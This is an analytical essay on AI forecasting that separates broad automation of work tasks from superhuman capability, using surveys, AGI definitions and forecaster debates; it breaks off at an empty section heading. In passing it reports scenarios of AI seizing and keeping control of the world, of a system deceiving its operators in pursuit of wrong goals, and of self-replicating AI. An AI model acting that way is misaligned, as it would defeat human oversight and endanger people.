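# Forecasting near-term AI milestones: telling task automation from superhuman capability

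## The two predictions and how they relate

People who forecast near-term artificial intelligence (AI) often make claims such as "AI will do most white-collar work within seven years". Two readers can accept that claim and expect different things. One expects software that drafts letters and reconciles accounts about as well as current staff. The other expects a machine that thinks better than any living lawyer, engineer or scientist, and assumes it will automate office work along with everything else.

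The broad automation claim is that AI will be able to do most work tasks at an acceptable standard and cost by 31 December 2033, seven years from the end of 2026. The superhuman claim is that AI will exceed the best humans in nearly all intellectual fields by the same date.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, gave a real example of the broad automation claim, applied to desk work, in an interview that Fortune (2026) reported on 13 February. He expected "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". TechRadar gives the rest of the quotation: for lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff, "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months, which means by about August 2027. Suleyman was talking about tasks and ordinary human performance, but some coverage presented his prediction as one about jobs. TechRadar's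 report described AI replacing job roles, and NDTV Profit's was titled *Microsoft AI Boss Warns Most Office Jobs Will Be Gone*. *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026) then reported Suleyman's view in June that AI would automate mundane tasks but would not take over white-collar jobs in the next 18 months, and called this a reversal. It need not be a reversal about jobs, since the February quotation was about tasks, but it does narrow his prediction from most professional tasks to mundane ones.

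### Tasks, occupations and standards of comparison

In its review of automation forecasts, the research organisation Epoch AI uses the economist David Autor's definition of a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output", such as performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy. An occupation is a bundle of tasks plus the work of coordinating them, which includes deciding what to do first and noticing when two results conflict. Epoch AI points out that technology has dramatically changed the tasks of secretaries and software engineers, but both occupations still exist.

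A forecast can change greatly depending on whether it assesses tasks or whole jobs. According to Epoch AI, Frey and Osborne asked AI researchers in 2013 whether 70 whole occupations could be fully automated, extrapolated from the answers, and estimated that about half of US employment was at high risk. Arntz and colleagues redid the analysis task by task in 2016 and found 9% at high risk across the OECD countries. Both figures reflect the technology of their time and are no guide to 2033, but a forecaster who mistakes "most tasks" for "most jobs" can make an equally large error.

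A task is automatable if AI can do it without human help, and automated once AI does it. Most of the methods that Epoch AI reviews rate whether tasks are automatable in principle, leaving out cost, incentives and the reorganisation of work. The broad automation claim also requires an acceptable cost, but it does not require adoption. If a law firm keeps its paralegals although software could review the documents as well for less, that is not evidence against the claim. Evidence that AI can assist workers does not support the claim either. Eloundou and colleagues (2023), whose study Epoch AI also covers, asked whether a system like ChatGPT could more than double the speed of a task, but a worker who finishes in half the time is still doing part of it.

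The term "human-level" is vague unless it specifies which humans AI is being compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample is a sensible baseline for memory or attention but a poor one for drafting contracts, which its median member has never done. For paid work, the better comparison is with people who have the relevant skill. The most important standard below is expert parity, meaning output that qualified judges rate at least as good as a working professional's.

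"Superhuman" has the opposite difficulty, because the people a system must outperform are rare. The most demanding profile Burnell and colleagues describe is a system in the 99th percentile of their sample on all ten mental faculties they list, from perception to social cognition. They concede that no practical sample captures the full scope of human ability. A sample of a few thousand ordinary adults will probably include no leading mathematician, so a system could beat everyone in it and still be worse at mathematics than the best mathematicians.

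### Breadth and height

A system's breadth, meaning how many tasks it can do, is separate from its height, meaning how well it performs compared with a particular group of humans. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) arranges the two in a grid, calling breadth "generality" and height "performance". The researchers, at Google DeepMind, wanted to clarify the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which people use for anything from a versatile chatbot to a machine that surpasses everyone. Above the lowest performance level, they compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill.

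| Performance | Narrow (a defined task or set of tasks) | General (a wide range of non-physical tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT as of September 2023 |
| 2. Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Smart speakers | "Competent AGI": a competent general assistant |
| 3. Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | "Expert AGI" |
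| 4. Exceptional: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | "Exceptional AGI" |
| 5. Superhuman: better than all humans | Stockfish, AlphaFold | "Artificial superintelligence": a general superhuman system |

Chess shows how independent performance and breadth are. Morris and colleagues classify both Deep Blue, the IBM machine of the 1990s, and the modern engine Stockfish as narrow systems, placing Deep Blue at level 4 and Stockfish at level 5. Two decades of progress made chess programs stronger but no broader. A competent general assistant would match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, but might well lose at chess to a strong club player. When they wrote in September 2023, Morris and colleagues knew of no general system above level 1.

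The superhuman claim belongs in the bottom right corner of the grid, or very near it. Level 4 is not enough, because in a profession of a million people, ten thousand would still outperform a system at the 99th percentile. The broad automation claim belongs in the general column at around level 2, but it fits less closely. The grid leaves out physical tasks, which make up much of paid work, and doesn't account for cost. Some tasks also need less than median skill, and an employer may accept output below the usual standard if it is cheap.

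Critics have found the breadth axis too coarse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five degrees of generality instead of two. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, explains that these degrees follow the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. The criticism matters here because the word "most" in the broad automation claim falls between narrow and general. Morris and colleagues expect the share of tasks a general system must pass to be very high but probably below 100%, and they specify neither the number nor the list of tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses ways of settling claims about AGI, says the grid makes generality explicit but finds no fixed procedure for revising the levels or the benchmarks behind them. The grid therefore helps classify a prediction but is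 not enough to decide whether it came true.

### Four possible outcomes

By the end of 2033 each claim will have come true or failed, which gives four combinations.

Both predictions could be wrong. AI in 2033 might still consist of excellent specialized systems and general assistants that need close human supervision. Stockfish, which plays chess, and AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, already outperform every human at those tasks, but neither has automated any bookkeeping. Superhuman ability in one field doesn't entail either prediction. Nor does superhuman ability in five or ten fields, if they share a feature that other work lacks, such as answers a computer can check.

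Broad automation could arrive without superhuman capability. Most work tasks, such as preparing an invoice or scheduling deliveries, do not require the best person in the world. A system that worked as well as a decent employee, was cheap enough and needed no supervision could take on most such tasks without matching the best litigators or mathematicians. So evidence that AI matches ordinary professionals, however extensive, does not establish the superhuman claim.

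The superhuman claim could come true without the automation claim. An AI might out-think every specialist in nearly all intellectual fields and still be unable to wire a house or turn a patient in bed, because robots had lagged behind. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk of AI takeover, calls it plausible that AI systems could seize and keep control of the world while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. Cost could also slow automation, and it does not always fall from one model to the next. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's newest public model, GPT-6 Astra, costs about 75% more per task than its predecessor on evaluations of general intelligence. Poor reliability could slow automation too. At the start of 2026, Cotra observed that AI agents surpassed human experts on one-shot tasks yet succeeded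 less often on long, open-ended projects, which she attributed to weak memory and an inability to learn on the job.

This combination is much less plausible if "work" means only work at a computer. A system that beats the best humans in nearly all intellectual fields could, almost by definition, do most desk tasks, and only price, speed or unreliability could keep it from being used for them. A forecaster should therefore decide whether physical work counts before saying how the two claims relate.

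Both claims could come true together. Cotra's preferred milestone is a population of AI systems that could maintain its power plants, make its chips and keep copying itself if every human died. This comes close to requiring both, because it would take robots that can do a wide range of physical work as well as science beyond the human frontier. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten.

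The probabilities of the two claims don't determine the probability that both come true, because neither claim entails the other. Let *b* be the probability of the broad automation claim and *s* that of the superhuman claim. The probability of both is at most the smaller of *b* and *s*, and at least *b* + *s* − 1 or zero, whichever is larger. For example, if *b* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.2, it is between 0 and 0.2. It would be 0.12 if the claims were independent, but they almost certainly are not, since better general models make both more likely and a superhuman engineer should be good at designing robots. If the forecaster settles on 0.15, the probability is 0.45 for broad automation alone, 0.05 for superhuman capability alone, and 0.35 for neither. Writing out all four probabilities is a useful check, because people who find the 0.05 far too low or too high often discover that they had been using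 a different meaning of "work".

### OpenAI's definition of AGI and the dispute over Astra

The best-known definition of AGI mixes the two claims. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most economically valuable work" describes the range of work the systems can do, which resembles the broad automation claim. "Outperform humans" describes how well they do it, but doesn't specify which humans. The definition requires somewhat more than competence across the economy if the comparison is with typical workers, but comes close to the superhuman claim if it is with the best practitioners in each line of work.

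Morris and colleagues take the higher reading. They describe OpenAI's definition as a threshold of labour replacement, yet match it to Exceptional AGI, the 99th percentile, two levels above the Competent AGI that they think fits many other definitions. They also object that economic value seems to require deployment, and law or custom may keep a capable system out of use. OpenAI's other wordings do not settle which reading is right. Brockman and Sutskever, in *The OpenAI Mission*, kept the phrase about economically valuable work but wrote "automated" where the charter has "highly autonomous". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work and is closer to the superhuman claim. Some people outside the company set a very high bar, such as one definition collected in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025)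 that requires AI to beat the smartest humans at all cognitive skills.

The ambiguity mattered on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Franzen (2026), in *Welcome to the AGI era*, presented the remark alongside the charter's definition. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Brockman believed the model qualified as AGI, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days earlier. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* noted that the launch materials made no formal claim of AGI. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived but did not define it. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded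 that such announcements confuse the debate, and that Astra's advances in areas like programming did not show general capability.

Much of this argument was about height, or how capable Astra is in particular fields, versus breadth, or how many kinds of work it does well. Astra's most striking results were near-perfect scores in mathematics, unfamiliar puzzles and exploiting software flaws, which are evidence of height. The charter's definition covers most work, and the evidence for that breadth was mixed. Live Science reports that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis ranked Astra markedly lower than its predecessor on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, concluded that the public evidence did not show that Astra outperformed humans at most economically valuable work. Business Standard divided the definition into breadth and autonomy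 and saw Astra's advance mainly in autonomy, but that division leaves out which humans Astra must outperform.

Better wording would have settled only part of the dispute. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs the puzzle test, declined to call Astra AGI because its puzzles are closed, rule-bound environments unlike the real world, and that objection applies under either reading of the charter. Months earlier, in a similar dispute, the commentator Dean Ball had argued that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition. Cotra had disagreed because the model could not yet, for example, run a profitable vending machine. She complained that people interpret phrases like "virtually all" and "cognitive tasks" in massively different ways, and advised forecasters to describe the consequences they care about instead.

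### Consequences for policy

Employment policy depends mainly on the prediction of broad automation. A labour ministry deciding whether to expand retraining or unemployment insurance needs to know how many tasks AI can do at an acceptable price and how fast employers will hand them over. Whether AI can also outdo the best physicists hardly matters for that decision. Safety policy depends far more on the level of skill AI reaches. Morris and colleagues associate job displacement with Expert AGI and expect most of the extreme risks, such as a system that deceives its operators in pursuit of the wrong goal, at the Exceptional and superhuman levels. They think the danger below Expert AGI comes mainly from what people do with the systems.

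A government that treats the two predictions as one may take healthy employment figures as a sign that no dangerous AI exists, even though a superhuman AI without robots would leave many jobs unaffected for a while. Or it may wait until AI surpasses experts to help displaced clerks, even though AI of ordinary competence is enough to displace them.

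## Finding out which prediction a forecast makes

Anyone who relies on someone else's forecast has to work out which of the two predictions it makes, and a headline seldom gives enough detail to tell. Small differences in wording can change the date a lot. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that, for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

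### A checklist

These nine questions cover most of the differences between forecasts.

| Ask about | How to read the answer |
|---|---|
| Unit: task, project or occupation | Single tasks fit the broad automation claim. Projects add planning and coordination. Whole occupations demand more than the claim does, and come closer to the superhuman claim if they include research scientists and surgeons. |
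| Share covered | "Most" fits broad automation. "All" or "virtually all" takes in the hardest work and so points towards the superhuman claim. |
| Standard of quality | Work that a practitioner would accept fits broad automation. Work better than anyone now produces fits the superhuman claim. |
| Comparison group | Typical workers indicate broad automation, and the best people or teams indicate the superhuman claim. The 90th percentile lies between them. |
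| Reliability | Broad automation needs a success rate that an employer could live with. The superhuman claim needs repeated wins over top experts. One spectacular result establishes neither. |
| Cost | A price limit suggests broad automation. The superhuman claim has none. |
| Human help | Both claims exclude it. If a person may correct the output, the forecast is about assistance. |
| Physical work | Including it makes broad automation harder to reach and hardly affects the superhuman claim. |
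| Feasibility or adoption | Both claims concern feasibility. A forecast of adoption can fail even if both come true. |

The comparison group and the share covered usually matter most. Suleyman's prediction about "most, if not all, professional tasks" specifies the unit, but AI could do most of these tasks many years before it does all of them, and he gave no comparison group, success rate or price. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is much easier to classify. It projects that by 2030 AI will complete most text-based tasks at minimally sufficient quality, with 88% to 97% success, which is a broad automation forecast restricted to text. When a forecaster leaves one of the nine questions open, assigning a probability to each reading is safer than choosing the one that seems natural.

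### The AI Impacts surveys

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about two milestones that sound almost the same. High-level machine intelligence is unaided AI that can accomplish "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour arrives when "for any occupation, machines could be built to carry out the task", again better and more cheaply. AI Impacts randomly assigns each respondent one of the two milestones, so the two groups should hold similar views about AI. It tells both groups to ignore cases where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

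The groups have nevertheless given very different dates. AI Impacts based its 2023 forecast of the date of full automation on 774 survey responses. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the results of the latest edition of the survey, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The years below are when the combined forecast reaches 50%.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
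|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Researchers gave the 2024 answers in December of that year, so the answers are older than their publication date suggests. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in such venues.

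If an occupation is just a complicated task, a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation cannot come later than such a machine. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* that the two dates cannot both hold in any meaningful sense. AI Impacts has suggested several explanations for the gap between them, but does not know why it is so large.

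Some respondents may have overlooked the instruction about feasibility and forecast when employers would actually replace people. Even a review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which contradicts the survey's wording. A researcher hurrying through the questionnaire could make the same mistake. As a considered forecast, however, this reading is hard to believe. Firms would have to keep paying people for more than half a century to do work that machines did better for less, while competitors were free to switch.

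Another possible cause is that AI Impacts asked only the first group to assume that science continues without major disruption. Suppose the first group's forecast would reach 80% by 2116. If both groups had the same event in mind, then for the second group to be at 50% by that year, it would have to assign a 37.5% chance to a disruption that prevents the event, since 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5. That is a large probability for a disruption that the questionnaire did not ask them to consider.

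The word "task" is a more promising explanation. Respondents may have thought of tasks as short, well-specified and mental, and of occupations as including physical work and vague responsibilities. The preceding questions would have encouraged this. The first group had just considered four items from a list of 39 fairly narrow tasks, while the second had considered four occupations. Two of the occupations, surgeon and AI researcher, received later dates than any task on the list. AI Impacts could test this explanation with its existing data by checking whether respondents who happened to see harder tasks gave later dates for "every task".

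The later dates are also fragile because of how they are calculated. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. Both steps require judgement. Some respondents only gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so for them a date like 2116 comes from extending a curve decades beyond their last answer. Asking for probabilities in fixed years, instead of years for fixed probabilities, also pushed the date for high-level machine intelligence back by about 20 years, even though the definition stayed the same.

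The gap is much smaller at the 10% mark than at the median. In the 2023 survey, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports in full, the combined forecast reached a 10% chance in 2027 that machines could do every task, and in 2037 that they could do every occupation. These early probabilities are more useful than the medians for a question that closes in 2033. The two dates still differ by ten years, most likely because respondents thought of different work when they read "task" and "occupation".

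### Cotra's thresholds

Cotra avoids the word "task" by asking what would happen to a whole sector of the economy if its people stopped working. To make her definitions easier to compare, let *T* be the sector's output with people and machines together, *M* its output with machines alone, and *H* its output with people alone.

- A sector reaches adequacy when *M* first rises above zero, so that machines can make some progress unaided, however slowly.
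- It reaches parity when *M* is at least *H*, so that losing the machines would do more damage than losing the people.
- It reaches supremacy when *M* exceeds *T*, so that output would rise if the people left.

Farming depends heavily on machines but is not adequate. Cotra thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers had to give up their machines, but the tractors would stand idle without people, so *M* is zero. A sector can also reach parity while still depending heavily on people. If *T* is 100, *M* is 40 and *H* is 30, the sector has reached parity, even though removing the people would cut its output by 60%. This differs from expert parity, which compares one piece of work with another.

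In 2026 Cotra thought that AI research was very close to adequacy, and she would not have been totally shocked if it had already passed that point. She expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years after that, and supremacy within another year. Counting from 2026, these dates are roughly 2028, 2030 and 2031. AI production, which includes chip factories, mines and power plants, would follow once the resulting systems had learned to operate robots and enough robots existed.

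Adequacy falls far short of the broad automation claim, because an adequate sector might still lose 99% of its output without people. Parity across most sectors would be much closer, but people might still be doing most of the distinct tasks. Supremacy in one sector resembles the superhuman claim for that sector alone, but the match is imperfect because Cotra counts the cost and trouble of employing people. If a sector's staff slowed everything down, it could in principle do better without them before AI had matched the most gifted of them.

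### Lee's objections

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, debate the physical part of this sequence. Both use Cotra's preferred milestone, self-sufficient AI, meaning AI that could survive without humans. Cotra thinks it will probably arrive within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never arriving, and his median estimate is 50 years.

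Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world spread slowly even after they work. Six years before the conversation, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and concluded that they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown, but they still aren't, perhaps because of repairs, maintenance staff and thin margins. He expects a similar delay for humanoid robots, which also lack anything like the human hand and wear out quickly. Once a robot with all the necessary abilities exists, he thinks it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce between 100 million and a billion of them.

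Cotra replied that factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and that their software probably limits them more than their bodies do. She asked whether Lee would extrapolate if production of good robots were doubling annually. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, cumulative output would pass 10 million after ten years, 100 million after 14 and a billion after 17. Her date is compatible with that growth if about ten million robots are enough, but not if Lee's figures are right. The calculation assumes that no robot breaks down, and Lee answered that repair costs are harder to predict than production costs.

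Lee also doubts that machines could do all of the work. It is often cheapest to pair a specialised robot that does 99% of a job with a person who does the rest on site, for example at a particular mine in Chile. Much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory has also never been written down. Cotra expects companies to train AI on such knowledge because automating the work would be profitable, and more capable systems to work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks very intelligent AI might bypass robots by designing small, self-replicating biological machines. Lee does not rule this out, but thinks it could take decades.

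His objections apply much less to broad automation if physical work doesn't count. Cotra recalled that he had written that he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. A reader who took his 50-year median as a forecast about office work would badly misunderstand him. He and Cotra largely agree on what to watch: how many humanoid robots companies make, what they cost, how often they need repair, and how good their hands are. Cotra would also like a count of the people needed to keep today's AI running, which she guesses is in the tens of millions.

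### Current forecasts compared

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines several milestones between ordinary automation and superintelligence. Two of them resemble Cotra's parity in that they compare people against AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define a Superhuman AI Researcher as an AI at roughly the level where a company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. Despite the name, people could still be better at parts of the research when AI reaches that level.

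Top-Expert-Dominating AI comes next. The group describes it as AI that can automate all white-collar work, which is a lower bar than the name suggests, in a passage from the update quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. The final stage is superintelligence, which AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition is slightly stronger than the superhuman claim.

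In August 2026, Eli Lifland and colleagues reported that their dates had hardly changed. On 10 November, they announced that they all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's median had been about 2030, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had put the chance of its arrival before 2029 at 50%. The biggest reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (range 1.3 to 3 times). According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might hold progress back, so outsiders cannot check an important part of the argument.

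The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI scientists, economists, industry figures and successful forecasters in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The median dates in the table are conditional on that happening. Combining the two medians gives only about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), which is easy to miss if one quotes the year alone.

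Readers have misunderstood another of the panel's questions, which asked forecasters to predict what share of panellists would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%. According to a note on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the report at first gave this as an ordinary probability, and the institute corrected it after a critic objected. The two can differ widely, because a forecaster who was certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would answer 23% while giving no chance to a majority choosing it.

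Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has two long-running questions about general AI. Both depend on a fixed set of tests. The dates below come from the site's list of 26 July 2026.

| Forecast | What AI must do | Date | Closest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | Pass a text-based Turing test, language puzzles, a school mathematics exam and a video game | August 2028 | Neither; modest breadth |
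| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | Pass a two-hour Turing test, academic questions and coding problems, and assemble a model car | October 2032 | Neither; some breadth, including physical skill |
| AI Futures Project, Superhuman AI Researcher | Be worth more to an AI company than the best human researchers | Probably 2027, without a slowdown | Superhuman claim, in one field |
| AI Futures Project, Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Superhuman claim; would also cover desk work |
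| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if before 2100 | Between the two |
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence | Do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 | More than broad automation |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labour | Do every occupation better and more cheaply than workers | 2098 | More than broad automation |

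No row matches the broad automation claim exactly. Forecasters tend to ask about all tasks or all occupations, but the last few occupations may take much longer to automate than the first half of all tasks. A late date for full automation of labour is therefore weak evidence against broad automation by 2033. The Metaculus questions are close to 2033 but have the opposite weakness, because a system could pass every listed test and still do bookkeeping poorly.

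### How much disagreement remains

The dates in the table run from 2027 to 2098. The last is for full automation of labour, and the next latest is 48 years earlier, in 2050. Because AI Impacts divided its respondents at random, the long gap between high-level machine intelligence and full automation of labour must come from the questions, not from one group being more optimistic than the other.

In an October 2026 poll, Cybernews asked 103 researchers about both AGI, defined as matching a well-trained human across a wide range of intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, defined as considerably exceeding the best experts. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% thought that AGI already existed, but only 5.9% thought that superintelligence did. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that over half believed AGI needed a technical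 breakthrough, compared with 69.6% for superintelligence. The sample is too small to show what the field believes, but the respondents did distinguish between the two levels when given definitions, and some would call today's systems general without calling them superhuman.

Different definitions cannot explain the gap of roughly 20 years between the forecasts of the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as demanding as the institute's AGI, because a system that dominates top experts also beats someone at the 90th percentile. It should therefore arrive no earlier, yet the AI Futures Project's forecasters give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Using one definition for both forecasts would widen the gap. It would also widen the gap between the forecasts for AI Impacts' high-level machine intelligence and the institute's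 AGI, because the AI Impacts milestone includes physical tasks and a price limit but is forecast to arrive eight years earlier.

Some of the disagreement is about how much to trust recent evidence. Mowshowitz uses the AI Futures Project's definitions and accepts that progress is speeding up, but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam is much more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles far shorter tasks in practice than the benchmarks imply, and that the gap is widening. Cotra and Lee define a milestone the same way, but their forecasts for it differ by some 40 years. In these cases, more careful wording clarifies what the two sides disagree about but doesn't settle it.

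### Two questions that can be settled

"AI will do most white-collar work by 2033" leaves almost every item on the checklist open. It could be a claim about task automation or about superhuman capability, so it needs a separate question for each. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes several traps to avoid when writing them. An exam may be much easier for AI than the job it stands for, as when GPT-4 passed the bar exam without being able to practise law. A vague milestone may be met by a stunt or a fluke. Real work also changes as AI improves. If AI fixes every software fault it can, only the faults it cannot fix will remain open, so its measured success rate on open faults will stay near zero however good it becomes.

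The first question, on broad automation of desk work, is whether AI sold to the public will be able to do more than half of computer-based work in the United States, weighted by hours, at an acceptable standard and cost by 31 December 2033.

- In the first half of 2027, a survey firm draws 400 working hours at random from those that a representative sample of US workers spend at computers. It records the task under way in each. Work that takes up more time is therefore more likely to enter the sample, and the list does not change afterwards.
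- In the first half of 2034, practitioners write a fresh version of each task, with the files and background information that a worker would have.
- The organisers may use any AI products on sale on 31 December 2033, in a set-up fixed on that day. A person may hand over the task and answer questions as a client would, but may not correct the output or choose between attempts.
- The AI does each task five times, and a professional with at least three years' experience does it once. Three other practitioners, who do not know which outputs are human, decide whether they would accept each one without edits.
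- The AI passes a task if at least two judges accept the output in at least four of the five attempts, and if no attempt contains an error that the judges consider seriously damaging.
- The total price of all five attempts, divided by the number accepted, must not exceed the professional's pay and employment costs for the same task.
- The question resolves yes if the AI passes more than 200 of the 400 tasks. If nobody has run the test by the end of 2034, a panel of five people named in 2027 decides by majority, from published evidence, whether the AI would have passed.

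Each sampled hour counts equally, so the proportion of tasks passed estimates the proportion of hours. With 400 tasks, the margin of error is about five percentage points. The question would almost certainly resolve yes if the true share were 60%, but it could easily resolve no if the share were 51%. Fixing the list in 2027 keeps later changes in the work from altering the test, though some of the tasks may be obsolete by 2034. Including the professional's output helps hide which work comes from AI and shows how often the judges reject ordinary human work.

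The second question, which tests the superhuman claim, is whether a single AI system will outperform the best human teams in nearly all intellectual fields by 31 December 2033.

- During 2027, an academic body publishes a list of 100 fields covering the sciences, engineering, medicine, law, business, government, the humanities and the arts. Purely physical skills do not count.
- The developer deposits a complete copy of the system with the organisers by 31 December 2033 and cannot change it afterwards. It need not be on sale, and there is no limit on its running cost.
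- In January 2034, a public lottery selects 30 of the 100 fields.
- Professional societies in each chosen field nominate a team of five from among its leading practitioners. The organisers pay them and offer a large prize for winning. They may use ordinary software but no AI models.
- Independent specialists write ten new problems in each field, each requiring up to two weeks. At least half must be judgement tasks. The AI has the same deadline and no human help.
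- Five expert judges compare the two answers to each problem without knowing which is which. If later events will show who was right, they may wait until the end of 2035.
- The AI wins a field by winning at least eight of its ten problems, and the question resolves yes if it wins at least 27 of the 30 fields. If the test does not take place, a panel named in 2027 decides by the same standard.

The lottery has to come after the deposit, because a developer who knew the fields could train the system for those 30 and neglect the others. The thresholds make a lucky pass unlikely. A system exactly as good as the human team would win eight or more of ten problems only about 5% of the time. If judges always identified the better side, a system that was weaker than the human teams in 20 of the 100 fields would still pass about 8% of the time, because the lottery might draw only a few of those fields.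 A system that was weaker in only five would pass about 97% of the time.

The ban on AI models for the human teams also matters because, if they could use AI, the contest would measure whether people still add anything to it, which is closer to Cotra's supremacy. The greatest practical difficulty is the amount of expert time needed. Three hundred problems at up to ten person-weeks each could take leading experts about 60 person-years. The fallback panel may well have to decide instead, so a forecaster should find out who sits on it.

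Neither question covers whether employers will have handed the work over to AI. Someone who reads "will do" literally needs another question, about the share of working hours that AI has replaced. They should expect a lower probability for it than for the first question.

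## Measuring how much work AI can do

Nobody has run the proposed test of computer-based work, but several groups have run smaller ones. They give AI tasks or projects that people do for pay, and measure how much of that work meets some standard. Their headline results published in 2026 range from 12% to more than 70%. These results could all be accurate, because the groups measured different things. A forecaster therefore needs to know how the researchers produced one of these numbers before using it.

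### How to measure automatability

Researchers first choose a population of work, such as every task in an official list of occupations or every project on a freelance website, and then draw a sample from it. The choice of sample can distort the result a lot. Leaving out work that AI obviously cannot attempt raises the score, while picking only work that is hard for current models lowers it. If AI passes 80% of a sample that represents only half of the population, and can do none of the other half, it can do 40% of the work overall.

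The next step is to set a standard of quality. Minimally sufficient quality, meaning that a practitioner would accept the output without edits, is a much lower standard than expert parity. Judges have to be familiar with the work. Ideally, several of them assess each output without knowing whether a person or a machine produced it, and they have enough time to find faults that aren't obvious. A wrong formula in a large spreadsheet, for example, may take an hour to find.

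The system also needs suitable tools and a budget. A model that can only write text will fail every video-editing job, however capable it is, so a test that gives it no software partly measures the set-up. A bigger budget lets the system check and redo its work. But a success that costs more than hiring a person doesn't support the broad automation claim, which requires an acceptable cost.

Even in the last step, reporting the share passed, researchers must choose whether to count tasks, working hours or money, and whether to give partial credit. A system that fills in nine of every ten boxes correctly on each tax return scores 90% with partial credit and 0% without it.

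### The MIT study of text-based tasks

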